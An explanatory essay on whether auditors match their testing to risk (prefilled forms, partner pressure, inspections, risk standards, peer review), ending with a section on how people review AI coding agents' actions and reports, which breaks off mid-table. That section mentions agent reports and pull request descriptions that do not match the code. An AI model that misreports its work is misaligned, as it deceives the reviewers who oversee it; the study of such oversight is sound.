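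Evidence from practice is less clear. *Auditors' Use of Brainstorming in the Consideration of Fraud* surveyed auditors about their fraud discussions on 179 engagements and found that the quality varied widely. According to NC State's *Study Finds Brainstorming Rules Can Lead to Real-World Success in Business Settings*, teams that had taken steps to hold good discussions used methods such as surprise inventory checks. But the auditors described their own meetings, and teams that run good meetings may be better at choosing tests anyway.

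A field experiment, *An Audit Partner-Led Field Intervention in Fraud Brainstorming*, avoids the second of these problems by changing the guidance that partners received on leading the discussions. Teams with the new guidance talked more about how managers might commit fraud and identified more fraud risks, including new ones. They also changed the balance of their responses between the nature of tests and their extent or timing. However, they did not plan more procedures overall, or more new or unpredictable ones.

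## Why last year's plan persists: prefilled papers, budgets and inspectors

Auditors usually plan with last year's file in hand and a budget to meet. A partner will review the plan and, if the client is a public company, an inspector may read it later. Any of these pressures could explain why researchers have often found in audit files that plans stay the same when a client's risk changes. Researchers can test each pressure separately in experiments by giving every auditor the same client and varying one condition at a time.

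### Forms that already contain last year's answers

Some audit firms copy last year's risk ratings, with the evidence for them, into the current year's form. If the auditor changes nothing, last year's ratings stay in place. Other firms supply a blank form, and the auditor looks up the old ratings in a separate file. In the sample for *Prepopulating Audit Workpapers with Prior Year Assessments* (Bonner, Majors and Ritter, 2018), 22% of auditors had used only prefilled forms, 28% only blank ones and 50% both.

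In *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors' Risk Assessment Accuracy*, Bonner and Majors (2025) found that auditors whose forms were prefilled with last year's ratings tended to keep them. These auditors worked faster than those without prefilled forms but were less accurate about risks that had changed. The experiment involved 111 junior auditors from several firms, with 14 months' experience on average. They read about a client's current circumstances and rated 19 risk factors from 1 to 5. Eight of the risks had risen since the previous year, six had fallen and five had stayed the same. Every auditor could consult last year's working papers, so both groups had the same information.

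An auditor got a changed risk right if the new rating moved in the correct direction. Auditors with blank forms got an average of 9.8 of the 14 changed risks right, and those with prefilled forms got 7.4. The prefilled group did better on the five unchanged risks, with 4.6 right against 3.1, because auditors with blank forms often changed ratings that should have stayed the same.

The better form therefore depends on how much the client has changed. If only four of the 19 risks had changed and auditors were as accurate as in the experiment, they would get about 16 ratings right with a prefilled form and about 12 with a blank one. The blank form leads to more correct ratings only if more than about 62% of the risks change. In the experiment 74% did, probably far more than at most real clients.

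But an auditor who misses a rise in risk may test too little, which is worse than raising a rating unnecessarily and mostly just wasting time. If four risks changed, an auditor with the prefilled form would miss about two of the changes, and one with the blank form about one. However, an auditor with the blank form can also mistakenly lower a rating that should have stayed the same.

Prefilled ratings could help explain why, in the Dutch and Japanese files, facts about the clients changed more than the ratings of inherent and control risk. Bonner and Majors say firms also prefill plans for substantive tests. Auditors may well copy those too, but the experiment only examined ratings.

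### A remedy, and the auditors it helped

In 2018 Bonner and colleagues tried two warnings to auditors, and neither reduced the effect of the prefilled form. The first reminded auditors that knowledge from earlier audits isn't sufficient and called for skepticism. The second added an example from the task. Backof, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Can combining judgment decomposition and notetaking improve group auditors' sensitivity*, describe similar failures in earlier attempts to improve auditors' response to qualitative risks, which are hard to express in figures.

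Bonner and Majors designed their remedy around three reasons people stick with a default. Auditors may take the prefilled rating as a sign that the firm accepts last year's answer. They may expect to regret wrongly changing a rating more than wrongly keeping it. And changing a rating takes effort, especially when the auditor has to choose between a 4 and a 5.

About half of the auditors in each group read that the firm's leaders wanted them to concentrate on whether each risk had risen, fallen or stayed the same, and not to worry about the exact number. According to the guidance, raising a rating when risk has risen makes the team more likely to find errors, and lowering one when risk has fallen saves hours.

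| Form and guidance | Changed risks right, out of 14 | Unchanged risks right, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilled, no guidance | 7.39 | 4.57 |
| Prefilled, with guidance | 9.26 | 4.48 |
| Blank, no guidance | 9.82 | 3.14 |
| Blank, with guidance | 10.11 | 3.89 |

The guidance clearly helped auditors with prefilled forms, who got almost two more changed risks right without doing noticeably worse on the unchanged ones. The evidence that it helped them more than it helped auditors with blank forms is weaker. The p-value for that comparison was 0.063 on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and would be about 0.13 on the usual two-sided test.

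Bonner and Majors's data cannot establish their claim that the guidance fully removed the harm from prefilled forms. The remaining gap of 0.85 risks was not statistically significant, but with only 27 or 28 auditors in each group, the true gap could be as large as 2.3, almost the same as the original gap.

The evidence is also weaker for risks that have risen, which matter most. In a preliminary summary of the experiment, Bonner reported that for risks that had fallen, the guidance helped auditors with prefilled forms significantly more than those without them. For risks that had risen, neither this extra benefit nor the overall effect of the guidance was significant, perhaps because the sample was too small. A firm that adopted the guidance on this evidence could be more confident of saving hours than of catching errors.

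The scoring also suited the remedy, because auditors who received it knew to concentrate on the direction of change, and changed risks were scored only on direction. If a firm's sampling rule requires different samples for a risk rated 4 and one rated 5, its auditors still have to choose the right number.

The guidance most helped auditors who felt most strongly that it was acceptable to keep last year's rating when unsure. Bonner and Majors estimated that the prefilled form reduced these auditors' correct ratings by 3.4 without the guidance and by 0.4 with it. For auditors who felt this least, the reduction was about one rating either way. The pattern was similar for auditors who cared less about accuracy, with reductions of 3.4 ratings without the guidance and 0.3 with it. The most accuracy-minded auditors lost little in either case.

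These patterns fit the idea that the guidance removed both an excuse and some of the effort. But the auditors described their attitudes after finishing the task, and those who had kept many old ratings may have been more inclined to call doing so acceptable. The measures of regret had no detectable effect. The questions about regret separated worries about wasted hours from worries about missed errors, rather than regret over changing from regret over not changing.

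### Anchoring on last year's plan

An auditor with a blank form may still anchor on last year's plan. Callahan Hill (2001), in *Planned audit hours*, tested whether auditors follow a "same as last year" strategy when they set the hours for an audit. In the first of three cases, auditors were only asked to be efficient. The second case added a material error from the previous year, highlighted in the list of account balances. In the third, the previous year's audit had found a material error in one area and none in the others. In all three cases, auditors planned significantly fewer hours than the previous audit had taken, and they suggested various ways to save the time.

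So auditors don't automatically repeat last year's hours, at least when someone asks them to economize. But the result doesn't rule out anchoring, which predicts that people adjust, but too little. Suppose one group of auditors learns that last year's audit took 400 hours, and another group, with the same client, learns that it took 600. If the groups plan 350 and 500 hours, both have made cuts, but their plans still differ by 150 hours because they started from different figures. A researcher can detect this only by varying last year's hours, whereas Callahan Hill's cases differed in last year's errors.

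The cuts do not look like a response to risk either, since the auditors planned fewer hours even when the previous year's accounts had contained a material error.

Fay, Jenkins and Popova (2015), in *Effects of awareness of prior-year testing strategies and engagement risk*, came closer to isolating the effect of last year's plan. They asked 64 practicing auditors to plan a response to fraud risk on either a high-risk or a low-risk engagement. Only some knew which fraud tests the previous year's team had used, and those auditors anchored on them.

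Auditors who did not know last year's plan wrote plans that were hardly more original, concentrating on areas that auditors generally regard as risky and on their firm's standard procedures. Taking away last year's plan therefore doesn't guarantee a plan that fits the client, because the auditor can use the firm's template instead. This is a reason to doubt that changing the audit team would be enough to fix an audit program that persists from year to year, even though new teams at the Dutch clients did influence the planning.

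Fay and colleagues did find one advantage of starting fresh. On high-risk engagements, auditors who didn't know last year's tests were more likely to want help from a forensic specialist, an expert in investigating fraud. The finding is tentative because each of the four groups had only about 16 auditors, but it suggests that last year's plan may make a difficult problem look solved, so auditors see less need to ask for help.

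### What the partner asks for

Callahan Hill's auditors were all asked to work efficiently. In *The Effect of Partner Preferences on the Development of Risk-Adjusted Program Plans*, Bierstaker and Wright (2005) varied what the partner wanted. Sixty-one auditors planned the tests of a client's revenue cycle, which runs from sales to cash collection. Some learned that the partner preferred efficiency, and others that the partner wanted a balance between efficiency and an effective audit.

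Unlike the auditors who kept outdated ratings on prefilled forms, auditors whose partner preferred efficiency recognized that risk was higher than the year before, but they did not change the audit program to match. Auditors whose partner wanted a balance planned more tests and more hours. One sentence about the partner's wishes was apparently enough to cause this difference.

The partner's preference also affected the ratings. Auditors whose partner wanted a balance rated risk higher, even though all the auditors read about the same client. The others may have been reluctant to record a risk they didn't expect to have time to address. If this happens in real audits, researchers who compare plans with ratings will underestimate how much risk auditors leave unaddressed, because the budget has already lowered the ratings.

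Bierstaker and Wright's result is strong evidence that cost pressure can stop auditors from responding to risk, but it doesn't show how often partners apply that pressure. In the firms that Bell and colleagues studied, riskier clients did get more hours, so at least some partners allowed for the extra work. Allowing for it is harder when the fee is fixed, because the audit firm has to pay for the additional testing itself.

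*Partner Rotation and PCAOB Inspections*, Winn's experiment with experienced auditors, found that they reduced their effort in the year before US rotation rules required a partner to hand over the client. A partner's upcoming departure does not make the client less risky, so this reduction does not follow from the audit risk model. The auditors also increased their effort when the risk of a PCAOB inspection was high.

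### Planning for the inspector

PCAOB inspectors examine selected parts of selected audits. An auditor who can guess which accounts inspectors will choose has a reason to test those accounts more, even if the accounts are unlikely to contain errors. Detzen, Gold and Wright (2024), in *The Impact of Account-Level Inspection Risk on Audit Program Planning Decisions*, tested this with 182 experienced auditors by varying how likely inspectors were to examine an account.

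Auditors planned more hours for an account when it was likely to be inspected, and fewer for other accounts, even those with a high risk of misstatement. According to *The Impact of Account-Level Inspection Risk on Audit Program Planning Decisions*, a summary by the American Accounting Association, they planned about seven more hours for trade receivables when inspection risk was high, although the risk of error was the same.

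A large enough shift like this can cause auditors to miss more errors. Suppose the chance of a tolerable-sized error is 5% in receivables and 20% in inventory, each account is 20 times the tolerable error, and the auditor can check 74 items. Under the sampling formula used earlier, the auditor checks 23 items in receivables and 51 in inventory, and misses about 3 errors per 100 audits. If the auditor swaps the two sample sizes because inspectors are interested in receivables, the auditor misses almost 7.

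Detzen and colleagues showed that inspections can pull an audit plan away from risk, but not that they keep the plan the same from year to year. Inspections would have that effect if inspectors focused on the same accounts every year, because auditors would always have a reason to test those accounts heavily. If inspectors changed their focus often, plans would change often too, but in response to inspectors rather than risk. The American Accounting Association suggests that regulators consider more random inspections, which auditors would find harder to predict.

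However, the PCAOB is more likely to select risky audits, which can give auditors a reason to respond to differences in risk between engagements. Choosing whole engagements at random could remove that reason. In *How do Risk-Based Inspections Impact Auditor Behavior*, participants made audit decisions about a riskier and a safer client over 20 rounds. When inspectors were more likely to choose the riskier client, inspections increased effort for that client only. Inspections also made participants more anxious, which led to worse decisions about the safer client.

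Mike Wilkins and coauthors also found benefits in real audits. At clients that inspectors seemed more likely to select, auditors put in more effort and reported more serious weaknesses in controls, and the clients were less likely to later correct their published accounts. The University of Kansas' *PCAOB risk-based inspection consequences evaluated using new model* describes the benefits as larger than the costs. But the PCAOB keeps its selection method secret, so the researchers had to estimate each client's chance of selection. The features that attract inspectors could also lead auditors to work harder for other reasons.

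Inspections can therefore strengthen the link between risk and total effort across clients while weakening the link between risk and effort across a single client's accounts. This would fit the archival results, where hours generally followed risk more closely than the tests of receivables did. But it can't be the main reason for those results, because Bedard, Mock and Wright, and Quadackers and colleagues had all found stable programs before the PCAOB existed.

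### Tests that are easy to defend

A standard program also protects auditors from blame. If an error turns up later, an auditor who ran every test on the firm's list can point to the list, while one who replaced a test has to explain why, even if the change was reasonable at the time. Keeping last year's tests offers similar protection, since the previous team ran them and a partner approved them.

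If this explanation is right, auditors should add tests more readily than they remove them, because an unnecessary test takes hours but rarely leads to a complaint. In Joyce and Biddle's 1981 experiment, auditors did raise sample sizes more readily than they cut them. The explanation also fits the auditors who didn't know last year's fraud tests and turned to the firm's standard procedures. But both groups may just have been cautious.

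Callahan Hill's auditors cut hours willingly, which seems to contradict the prediction, but they had been asked to be efficient and could defend the cuts by citing that request. Auditors can also cut hours without removing a test from the list.

*Gauging risk assessment and response processes* (Journal of Accountancy, 2020) offers some evidence that auditors do some work mainly to have it on file. In this interview, three researchers discuss their survey of experienced auditors about 83 recent engagements. The auditors identified client controls for about 70% of the risks they described, as the standards call for, but planned to rely on the controls in only about 30% of those cases. They then tested 18 of the 27 controls they had planned to rely on. They concluded that 15 of the 18 were effective and reached no conclusion about the other three.

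Susan Albring, Mark Beasley and Omar Watts, who ran the survey, found that auditors were complying with the standards and carried out substantive procedures for 154 of 156 risks. An auditor can also identify a control and then reasonably decide that testing the account directly is cheaper. The survey therefore doesn't show that fear of blame shaped the plans, and none of the experiments described here varied who would be blamed for a missed error. Fear of blame has the least direct evidence of all these explanations.

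### When keeping the plan may be sensible

In the same survey, almost all the risks had already been identified in the previous year's audit, and 41% of respondents changed their overall approach in response to risk, most often by changing the staffing rather than the procedures. Beasley wondered whether auditors were "lulled into their routine approach", but also thought making few changes "makes some sense". The 59% who kept their approach may have had nothing new to address.

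A stronger defense of reusing last year's audit program with few changes is that risk ratings may be too inaccurate to deserve much attention. The accounting researcher William Waller tested their accuracy in 1993, using the files of KPMG Peat Marwick, one of the largest audit firms. The files covered 215 engagements and about 5,000 ratings of inherent and control risk for receivables, inventory and trade payables. The auditors had rated each of the client's claims about an account, known as assertions, such as that the receivables exist. The files also recorded whether the auditors had found an error larger than the tolerable amount.

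Errors were more common for some assertions than for others, but auditors typically gave every assertion in an account the same rating. After Waller allowed for control and detection risk, higher inherent risk ratings tended to go with more detected errors, but the association was weak. Auditors usually set control risk at the maximum, probably because that rating lets them skip tests of the controls. If so, the rating is weak evidence of how good the controls are.

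Auditors lose little by ignoring ratings that carry little information, but a low correlation between ratings and errors can be misleading because material errors are rare. Suppose an auditor rates half of all accounts high-risk and half low-risk, and 10% of all accounts contain an error equal to the tolerable error. Each account is again worth 20 times the tolerable error, and the auditor can test an average of 30 items per account. If the auditor tests 30 items in every account, they miss 2.23 errors per 100 accounts. The table shows how much the auditor gains by following the ratings.

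| Chance of an error, high-rated and low-rated accounts | Correlation between rating and error | Best samples, high-rated and low-rated accounts | Errors missed per 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% and 8% | 0.07 | 34 and 26 | 2.19 |
| 15% and 5% | 0.17 | 41 and 19 | 1.93 |
| 18% and 2% | 0.27 | 52 and 8 | 1.34 |

In the first row, following the ratings prevents only 2% of the missed errors, so an auditor could sensibly ignore the ratings. In the last row it prevents 40%, although the correlation is still only 0.27. Ratings with a "low" association can therefore be anything from nearly useless to well worth following.

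Waller's other main result was that the association between inherent risk and errors was considerably stronger when the analysis included only the most important assertion for each account. Auditors seem to have thought carefully about the assertion that worried them most and filled in the rest mechanically. That supports following the careful ratings and ignoring only the mechanical ones.

Poor ratings may be a result of audit programs that rarely change, as well as a reason for them. An auditor who knows the plan will stay the same has little reason to spend an hour deciding between a 2 and a 3. If auditors copy ratings from year to year, the ratings become less accurate as the client changes. An individual auditor may then be right to disregard them, but the firm would still do better to improve and use them.

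The standards require some unpredictability in testing, so auditors could not justify running identical tests every year even if their risk ratings were worthless. They can also respond directly to facts, such as the loss of the employee who checks customers' credit, without first assigning the risk a number.

### Evidence that could separate judgment from inertia

The experiments on forms show that at least some of the persistence in ratings is inertia. Auditors with prefilled and blank forms had the same facts about the client and the same access to last year's ratings, but those with prefilled forms got an average of 2.4 fewer ratings right out of 14. The type of form would have made no difference if auditors had kept old ratings only because they judged them still correct. This reasoning applies less well to the partner's preference, since a partner may have good grounds for thinking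 that extra tests aren't worth their cost.

Researchers studying audit programs could combine Waller's data with the tests the auditors planned. If auditors ignore ratings only when they are poor, they should still follow good ones, so their testing should track inherent risk more closely for the most important assertion than for the others. If testing is equally unresponsive to risk for all assertions, poor ratings can't be the explanation.

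Comparing later outcomes at clients with revised and unrevised plans would be less reliable, because auditors are more likely to revise a plan where they see serious trouble. Those clients could have more errors afterwards even if the revisions helped.

An audit firm could avoid this problem with a field experiment. It would randomly choose half of its teams to write a plan from the client's current circumstances before opening last year's program, while the others worked as usual. If both groups found the same number of errors in the same hours, the old plans were probably good enough. If the first group found more, starting from last year's plan makes teams miss errors. Because material errors are rare, the firm would need nearly 700 audits in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15% in the share of audits that find one, so it would probably have to count smaller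 errors too.

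## Whether stricter auditing standards made testing follow risk

After frauds at Enron, WorldCom and other large companies in the early 2000s, standard setters required all auditors to assess risk more thoroughly and to document how their tests respond to it. If the new rules worked, testing should follow risk more closely in audits done after the change than in those done before it.

### What the newer standards require

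In 2003, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards apply in most countries outside the United States, issued new standards on how auditors assess risks (ISA 315) and how they respond to them (ISA 330). In 2006, the AICPA issued similar standards, SAS Nos. 104–111, for audits of private US companies. An auditor who rates the existence of receivables as high-risk now has to record which tests address that risk.

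The American standards also stopped auditors from rating control risk at the maximum without studying the client's controls. The Journal of Accountancy's *Risk-Based Audit Best Practices* (2009) explains that auditors must evaluate the design of the controls and check that the client has put them in place. Published three years after the standards took effect, the article still described auditors as fighting the "same as last year" habit and advised them to start each audit by asking what had changed at the client.

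The IAASB revised ISA 315 in 2019, and the AICPA made similar changes in SAS 145, which applies to financial years ending on or after December 15, 2023. The Journal of Accountancy's *New road map for risk assessment audit work* attributes SAS 145's focus on controls to the deficiencies that peer reviewers kept finding. Auditors must now rate inherent risk before they consider any controls. If they don't plan to test whether the controls work, they must base their tests on inherent risk alone. Auditors still decide how much testing each rating requires.

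### Finnish audits in 1996 and 2010

In *Responsiveness of auditors to the audit risk standards*, Niemi, Knechel and colleagues compared 81 Finnish audits from 1996 with 59 from 2010. Finland's professional association introduced the risk standards in 2006, and a 2007 law required auditors to follow international standards. The 1996 audits came from four of the six largest international firms, and the 2010 audits from one of those four. All the clients were fairly large, with sales above about €17 million in 1996 and €20 million in 2010.

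The researchers used three signs of higher risk: the partner rated the client's inherent risk as above average; inventory and receivables, which are hard to audit, made up an above-median share of its assets; and the company's owners also managed it. They expected auditors to work harder on such companies after a newer fraud standard, ISA 240, called for more skepticism about what managers tell them.

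The table shows how many more or fewer hours auditors spent on clients with each sign than on other clients in the same year. The equations control for client size, number of subsidiaries, internal controls, stock market listing and industry. Niemi and colleagues did not report an equation for junior hours, but their results for senior hours and the ratio of senior to junior hours imply the figures in the last two columns.

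| Sign of higher risk | All staff, 1996 | All staff, 2010 | Partners and managers, 1996 | Partners and managers, 2010 | Junior staff, 1996 | Junior staff, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above-average inherent risk | −4% | +168% | −23% | +228% | −14% | +216% |
| More inventory and receivables | −13% | −5% | −35% | −8% | −10% | +12% |
| Managed by its owners | −74% | −13% | −60% | −21% | −92% | −11% |

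The first row is weak evidence that the new standards made total hours follow risk, because partners rated only four of the 59 clients in 2010 as above average in risk. Those four got nearly three times as many hours as the others, whereas in 1996 partners' ratings made almost no difference. With so few riskier clients, the true difference in 2010 could plausibly be anywhere from slightly fewer hours to almost eight times as many. The evidence is a little stronger for partners and managers, whose response stayed significant when the researchers put all three signs of risk into one equation, but it depends on the same four clients.

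The clearest change was a 35% fall in total hours between 1996 and 2010 at clients without a high risk rating. Partners and managers cut their hours by half, while junior hours hardly changed. Testing safe clients less is consistent with the audit risk model, but 55 of the 59 clients in 2010 counted as safe by this measure, so the result shows little more than that audits in general got shorter. Hours at clients with a high risk rating rose by an estimated 81%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

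### Are owner-managed companies riskier?

Niemi and colleagues' main evidence of a stronger response to risk comes from owner-managed companies, of which there were about 20 in each year. Between 1996 and 2010, audit hours rose 79% for these companies and fell 46% for the rest. The p-value for the increase was 0.031 on a one-sided test, or about 0.06 on the usual two-sided test.

Whether this counts as responding to risk depends on how risky owner-managed companies are. Niemi and colleagues acknowledge that auditors would normally consider them safer, because managers who own the company have less reason to mislead its owners. If they are safer, audit hours followed risk less closely in 2010 than in 1996. If they are riskier, auditors corrected a serious mistake, but in 2010 they still spent no more hours on these companies than on others of the same size.

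Junior staff did the extra work. At owner-managed companies, the results imply that junior hours rose almost sevenfold, while partners' and managers' hours stayed about the same. The sevenfold figure probably exaggerates the change, because the equations use logarithms, which treat an increase from 2 hours to 14 the same as one from 20 to 140, and some of the 1996 audits seem to have used hardly any junior time. The direction still matches Luo's finding in China, where riskier clients got more junior hours rather than more attention from senior staff.

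Auditors did not spend significantly more hours on clients with a lot of inventory and receivables in either year. This measure is the closest to the early American studies of receivables, and it provides no evidence that the standards changed anything.

Firms charged more per hour for both safe and supposedly risky clients, so higher fees are poor evidence that auditors were responding to risk. At clients without a high inherent risk rating, hours fell by 35% but fees stayed about the same after inflation, so the price of an hour rose by about half. At owner-managed companies, fees rose by about 143%, much more than hours did.

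### What else changed in Finland

The standards applied to every audit firm, so Niemi and colleagues had no unaffected group to compare with. At least two other changes between 1996 and 2010 could have produced the same results.

By the end of the 1990s, most of the largest firms had adopted business risk auditing, in which auditors study a client's strategy and operations before planning their tests. The IAASB later built many of its ideas into ISA 315. Bell and colleagues found that an American firm using this approach in 2002, before the new standards existed, spent more hours on riskier clients. So the Finnish firms might have become more responsive to risk even without a change in the rules.

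Finland also introduced mandatory inspections in 2009, replacing checks by the profession itself. An auditor who repeatedly failed could lose the right to practice. In 2014 the inspectors passed 79% of 102 auditors, ordered a second inspection for 15% and rejected 6%. Failure to follow the international standards was one of the main reasons auditors did not pass. Auditors who plan their work with inspections in mind may have changed their hours more because of the inspections than because of the standards. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing countries that began inspections soon after adopting the standards with countries that waited several years.

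The change in the sample is less of a concern because the results were similar when Niemi and colleagues limited the comparison to firms that appeared in both years. But the audit firm collected the 2010 data itself, and the researchers could not check them. Partners returned usable answers for only 59 of the 110 clients selected.

Even without these problems, the study could not show whether auditors update their plans, because it runs separate level tests in 1996 and 2010 and does not follow any client from one year to the next.

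### What American peer reviewers found

Under an AICPA program, US firms that audit private companies have other accountants review their work every three years. *Taking the risk out of risk assessment* (Journal of Accountancy, 2018) reports that in the 2016 reviews, more than one firm in ten had failed to comply with AU-C 315 or AU-C 330, the US standards on assessing risk and responding to it.

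Some auditors had barely assessed risk. Others had rated the risks because the standards require it, then ignored the ratings when they chose their tests. Some repeated the same tests for every client in an industry, or bought a standard audit program and assumed it would suit the client. According to the AICPA article, virtually every audit has at least one significant risk, so a firm that never modifies its standard program is probably breaking the rules.

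In Accounting Today's *Significant and Pervasive Audit Deficiencies within Accounting Firms*, Dan Hevia, then chair of the AICPA's Peer Review Board, described auditors who labeled every risk "moderate" and ran a basic set of tests. Their tests matched their ratings only because the auditors tailored neither to the client.

Some of the failures may be only in documentation. The Journal of Accountancy's *Why risk assessment merits increased auditor focus* (2020) lists poor documentation of risks and responses among the failings that make an audit nonconforming. The Ohio Society of CPAs' *Risk assessment matters explained* (2018) reports that its reviewers doubted that one practitioner in ten did not know how to assess risk, and blamed practical implementation and documentation instead.

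OSCPA also describes the figure as one in ten audits rather than one in ten firms. The difference can be large. If reviewers examine five audits at each firm and find a single failure at one firm in ten, 10% of firms have failed but only 2% of audits have.

Later estimates of noncompliance are much higher. Wolters Kluwer's *Spotlight on Risk Assessment* (2020) cites a survey of peer reviewers in which more than half of 400 audits did not comply with the risk standards, and MACPA's *Risk assessment during the recovery* (2021) puts the share at nearly half. Noncompliance is unlikely to have risen fivefold in a few years. Reviewers probably looked harder after the AICPA made risk assessment a focus in 2019, and the 2016 figure was probably too low.

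Reviewers criticized how auditors assessed risk more often than how they responded to it. Wolters Kluwer's *How to avoid common risk assessment errors* (2022) reports that 25% of the matters reviewers raised in one review cycle concerned AU-C 315, the standard on assessing risk, and 16% concerned AU-C 330, the standard on responding to it. Because these are percentages of the matters raised rather than of the audits reviewed, they don't show how often tests failed to match the assessed risk.

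### Testing everything heavily

Many firms still don't plan their audits around risk. *Audit smarter by reassessing audit risk*, in the Journal of Accountancy, describes a December 2023 poll in which 50.3% of participating firms said they "beat up the balance sheet", meaning that they test its accounts heavily instead of concentrating on the risky ones. The firms were taking part in an AICPA webcast and may not be typical. The AICPA center that ran the poll has also found that partners often approve risk assessment forms well after the client's year end, too late for the forms to influence the plan much.

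Heavy testing everywhere may catch many ordinary errors, but it wastes hours on safe accounts and can miss new risks.

Peer review may encourage this approach. In a 2022 AICPA survey, 73% of respondents were reluctant to adapt the requirements when auditing simpler companies, mainly because they worried about peer review. Extra tests are easier to defend than missing ones, so reviews that should make testing follow risk could weaken that link when risk is low.

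The problems continued under the newest standard, SAS 145, which requires auditors to rate inherent risk before considering controls. *AICPA Peer Review Updates*, from the US accounting firm Maner Costerisan, reports that reviewers still find auditors who don't do this. Risk assessment is one of the AICPA's areas of focus for 2026, according to the firm's *Peer Review Newsletter*.

### More experienced staff for familiar risks

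Albring, Beasley and Watts's survey, published in 2020, shows what auditors did about specific risks more than a decade after the standards changed. The 83 auditors surveyed came from nine national and 12 regional firms, and each described up to two risks from a recent audit. The researchers analyzed 81 fraud risks and 76 other risks.

Few of the risks were new, most of the auditors kept their overall approach, and the main response was to change staff. In the Journal of Accountancy interview, the researchers said that auditors were more likely to add unpredictable tests for fraud risks and more experienced staff for other risks. The auditors also added more substantive procedures for fraud risks.

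The standards recommend assigning more experienced people, which is the opposite of the shift towards juniors at Finnish owner-managed companies. Experienced staff may notice problems that a junior would overlook, but only if the tests produce evidence of those problems.

The kinds of risk auditors named help explain why so many plans stayed the same. Of the 157 risks, 42 involved revenue recognition and 30 involved management override, in which managers bypass the company's controls. Under the standards, auditors are supposed to consider both at nearly every client, so neither is usually a reason to change last year's plan.

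Auditors can also document a response to a risk that suits it poorly. They worried about management override, yet 90% of the controls they identified as relevant to their risks were manual. A dishonest manager can override a manual control such as a manager's review of actual results against the budget.

The auditors chose which risks to describe and described them from memory, so they may have favored the ones they handled well. The researchers also had no comparable survey from before the standards changed, so they could not tell whether auditors had changed their testing even less under the old standards. Their results do show that auditors can follow the risk standards while changing their testing little from year to year.

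### Inspections of public company audits in 2025

PCAOB inspectors report a "Part I.A" deficiency when an auditor did not have enough appropriate evidence to support its opinion. In 2025 they examined parts of 780 audits by 143 firms. Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, gives the share of audits with such a deficiency:

| Audit firms | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
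| All firms inspected | 38% | 23% |
| US Big Four | 20% | 8% |
| US firms outside the global networks, inspected every year | 52% | 18% |
| US firms outside the global networks, inspected at least every three years | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign firms in the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |

These rates don't measure how often tests failed to match the assessed risk. An auditor can pass by testing every account heavily regardless of its risk rating, or fail by choosing the wrong test for a risk they identified. The rates should fall if auditors match their tests to risk better, but they would also fall if auditors did more work overall.

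The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) attributed the smaller improvement in 2024 to more in-person work, better training, larger national offices and closer supervision. It did not mention better matching of tests to risk. The PCAOB was still trying to identify the causes of the 2025 improvement when it published that year's results.

Inspections may also have become more lenient. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's Blue Sky Blog, points out that Ernst & Young's deficiency rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025, far too much to be chance. Over the same period, the SEC replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget. The post argues that the board or the SEC may have removed inspectors' proposed findings, but concedes that this is speculation.

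The rate fell most at US firms outside the global networks, so leniency towards the Big Four can't be the whole explanation. It rose slightly at foreign firms in those networks, which doesn't fit well with leniency towards all firms either.

The rates are hard to interpret because inspectors do not choose most audits at random. They select many for their apparent risk, and the industries and transactions they emphasize can change from year to year. In 2024, for example, they focused on regional banks and companies involved in mergers, among others. *PCAOB inspection reports*, by the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, warns that results may not represent all of a firm's audits or be comparable between years.

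Audits can appear to improve a lot just because inspectors change which ones they select. Suppose 10% of audits are difficult and have a 40% deficiency rate, and the rest have a 10% rate. The overall rate is then 13%. If 80% of the audits inspectors select are difficult, they will report a deficiency rate of 34%. If only half are difficult the next year, they will report 25%, even though no auditor has improved.

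The PCAOB does select some audits at random, and publishing their results separately would remove this problem if there were enough such audits. For each account in those audits, inspectors could also record the auditor's risk rating and whether the tests suited that rating. However, the PCAOB's board wants inspectors to examine each firm's overall system of quality control instead of deficiencies in particular audits, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*.

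## Whether people who review AI agents' work match their checking to risk

Like auditors, people who supervise AI agents must decide what to check most closely, and they do so many times a day. In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to study how these reviewers, mostly software developers, divide their attention. Researchers usually measured either how risky the work was or how much checking it received. The few who measured both used rough proxies, such as the number of hours a code change stayed open.

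### What a reviewer checks

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a checkout page. While it works, the agent may ask for permission to run a command or open a file, and the developer approves or refuses. When the agent finishes, it submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes that someone can read before merging it into the product's code. It also reports on its work, for instance that all the tests passed, and the reviewer has to decide whether to believe it.

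Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't always review its actions as closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Some of them may have been matching their checking to risk, since letting an agent read an ordinary project file is usually harmless. But an action can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

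There is less evidence on how people check agents' reports. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people who run software projects accepted fewer pull requests when the description didn't match the code, and took longer to merge those they did accept. So reviewers seem to notice at least some misleading reports.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act already requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Most coding agents probably fall outside the high-risk category.

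Of 1,000 popular software projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code, 118 had policies on AI, according to an analysis cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026). Of those policies, 74% required human involvement, but that requirement alone doesn't specify which work to check most closely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft told a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers.

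### Approving an agent's actions

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve almost everything it asks to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that they accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Anthropic took the later figure as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex.

The approval rate can't establish this, because most requests are safe. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous, and compare three reviewers:

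| Reviewer | Requests read closely | Dangerous requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
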